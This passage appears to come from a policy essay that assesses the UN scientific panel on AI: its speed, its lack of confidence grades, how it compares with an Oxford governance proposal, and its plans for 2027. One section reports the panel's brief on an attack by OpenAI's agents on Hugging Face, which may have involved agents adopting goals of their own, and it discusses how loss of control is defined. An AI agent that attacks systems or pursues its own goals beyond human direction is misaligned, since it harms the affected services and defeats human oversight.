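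The panel had no time for a full IPCC-style review, since the first expert review of an IPCC draft normally takes longer than the panel took to write its whole report. Although the panel worked quickly, the report's figures went only up to May, which Ressa said at the launch already felt like a while ago.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse for the missing grades. Ressa said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the members had already discussed how strong that evidence was. They could have recorded their conclusions in a few sentences for each main finding. The panel could also have invited written comments after publication and answered them in the next edition, without delaying the first.

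The panel moved quickly again in September, when it published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable.

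The press release gives two explanations for the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, while the "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief focuses on the second and neglects corporate responsibility. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent with a bad goal can do more damage when security is weak. Giving each explanation its own confidence level would show how well the evidence supports it.

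The brief also defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which applies only when there is no clear path to regaining control. An incident could therefore count as a loss of control under the brief but not under the report, even though Bengio helped lead both.

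### The Oxford proposal

Before governments agreed on the panel's structure, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed giving governments a formal role in its reports, to combine scientific independence with political support (*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025).

| | Panel as created | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 members | A committee of 15–20, and four working groups of 15–20 |
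| Current ties to industry | Members must disclose conflicts of interest | None allowed on the committee; up to three experts with such ties in each working group |
| Government approval | None | A council of 40 countries approves the report, by a two-thirds vote if necessary |
| Changes by governments | None | The council can change the text by a two-thirds vote |
| Dissent | No published procedure | Any country on the council can add a footnote |
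| Competing scientific views | Mandate to document disagreements | A norm of including all credible positions |

The two-thirds rule would stop one or two countries from blocking a sentence, as they could in Berlin. But it would also let 27 of the 40 governments overrule the experts and rewrite a finding. IPCC governments have less power to do this, because their summary must agree with the authors' chapters. Morse and colleagues accepted this political influence because they expected approval to make governments pay more attention to the report.

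Dissenting footnotes are safer, since they leave the experts' text intact and show who objects. But a government's footnote may reflect its interests more than the evidence, so it would not replace one from a scientist on the panel. The norm of including all credible positions would help more with scientific disagreement. If a few experts expected much larger effects than the rest, the report would have to include their view even if the group could not agree on it.

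None of this would provide an outside scientific review. The AI Policy Lab (2025), where Tucker and colleagues work, had proposed in a submission to the UN that a scientific advisory board oversee the panel and peer-review its work. Such a board could do part of the job of the IPCC's review editors, as long as its members did not also write the report.

### Plans for 2027

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to its launch announcement (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The next session of the Global Dialogue will take place in New York that year. Before then, the panel plans to hold structured consultations and work more closely with other scientists, and it will take the outcome of the Geneva meeting into account.

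The panel also plans more briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI governance. In November 2026, the UN Innovation Network's notice *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* announced a brief on how countries can develop the skills and institutions to benefit from AI. The plans in the preliminary report and the launch announcement do not include a grading scale, a formal round of outside review or the publication of comments.
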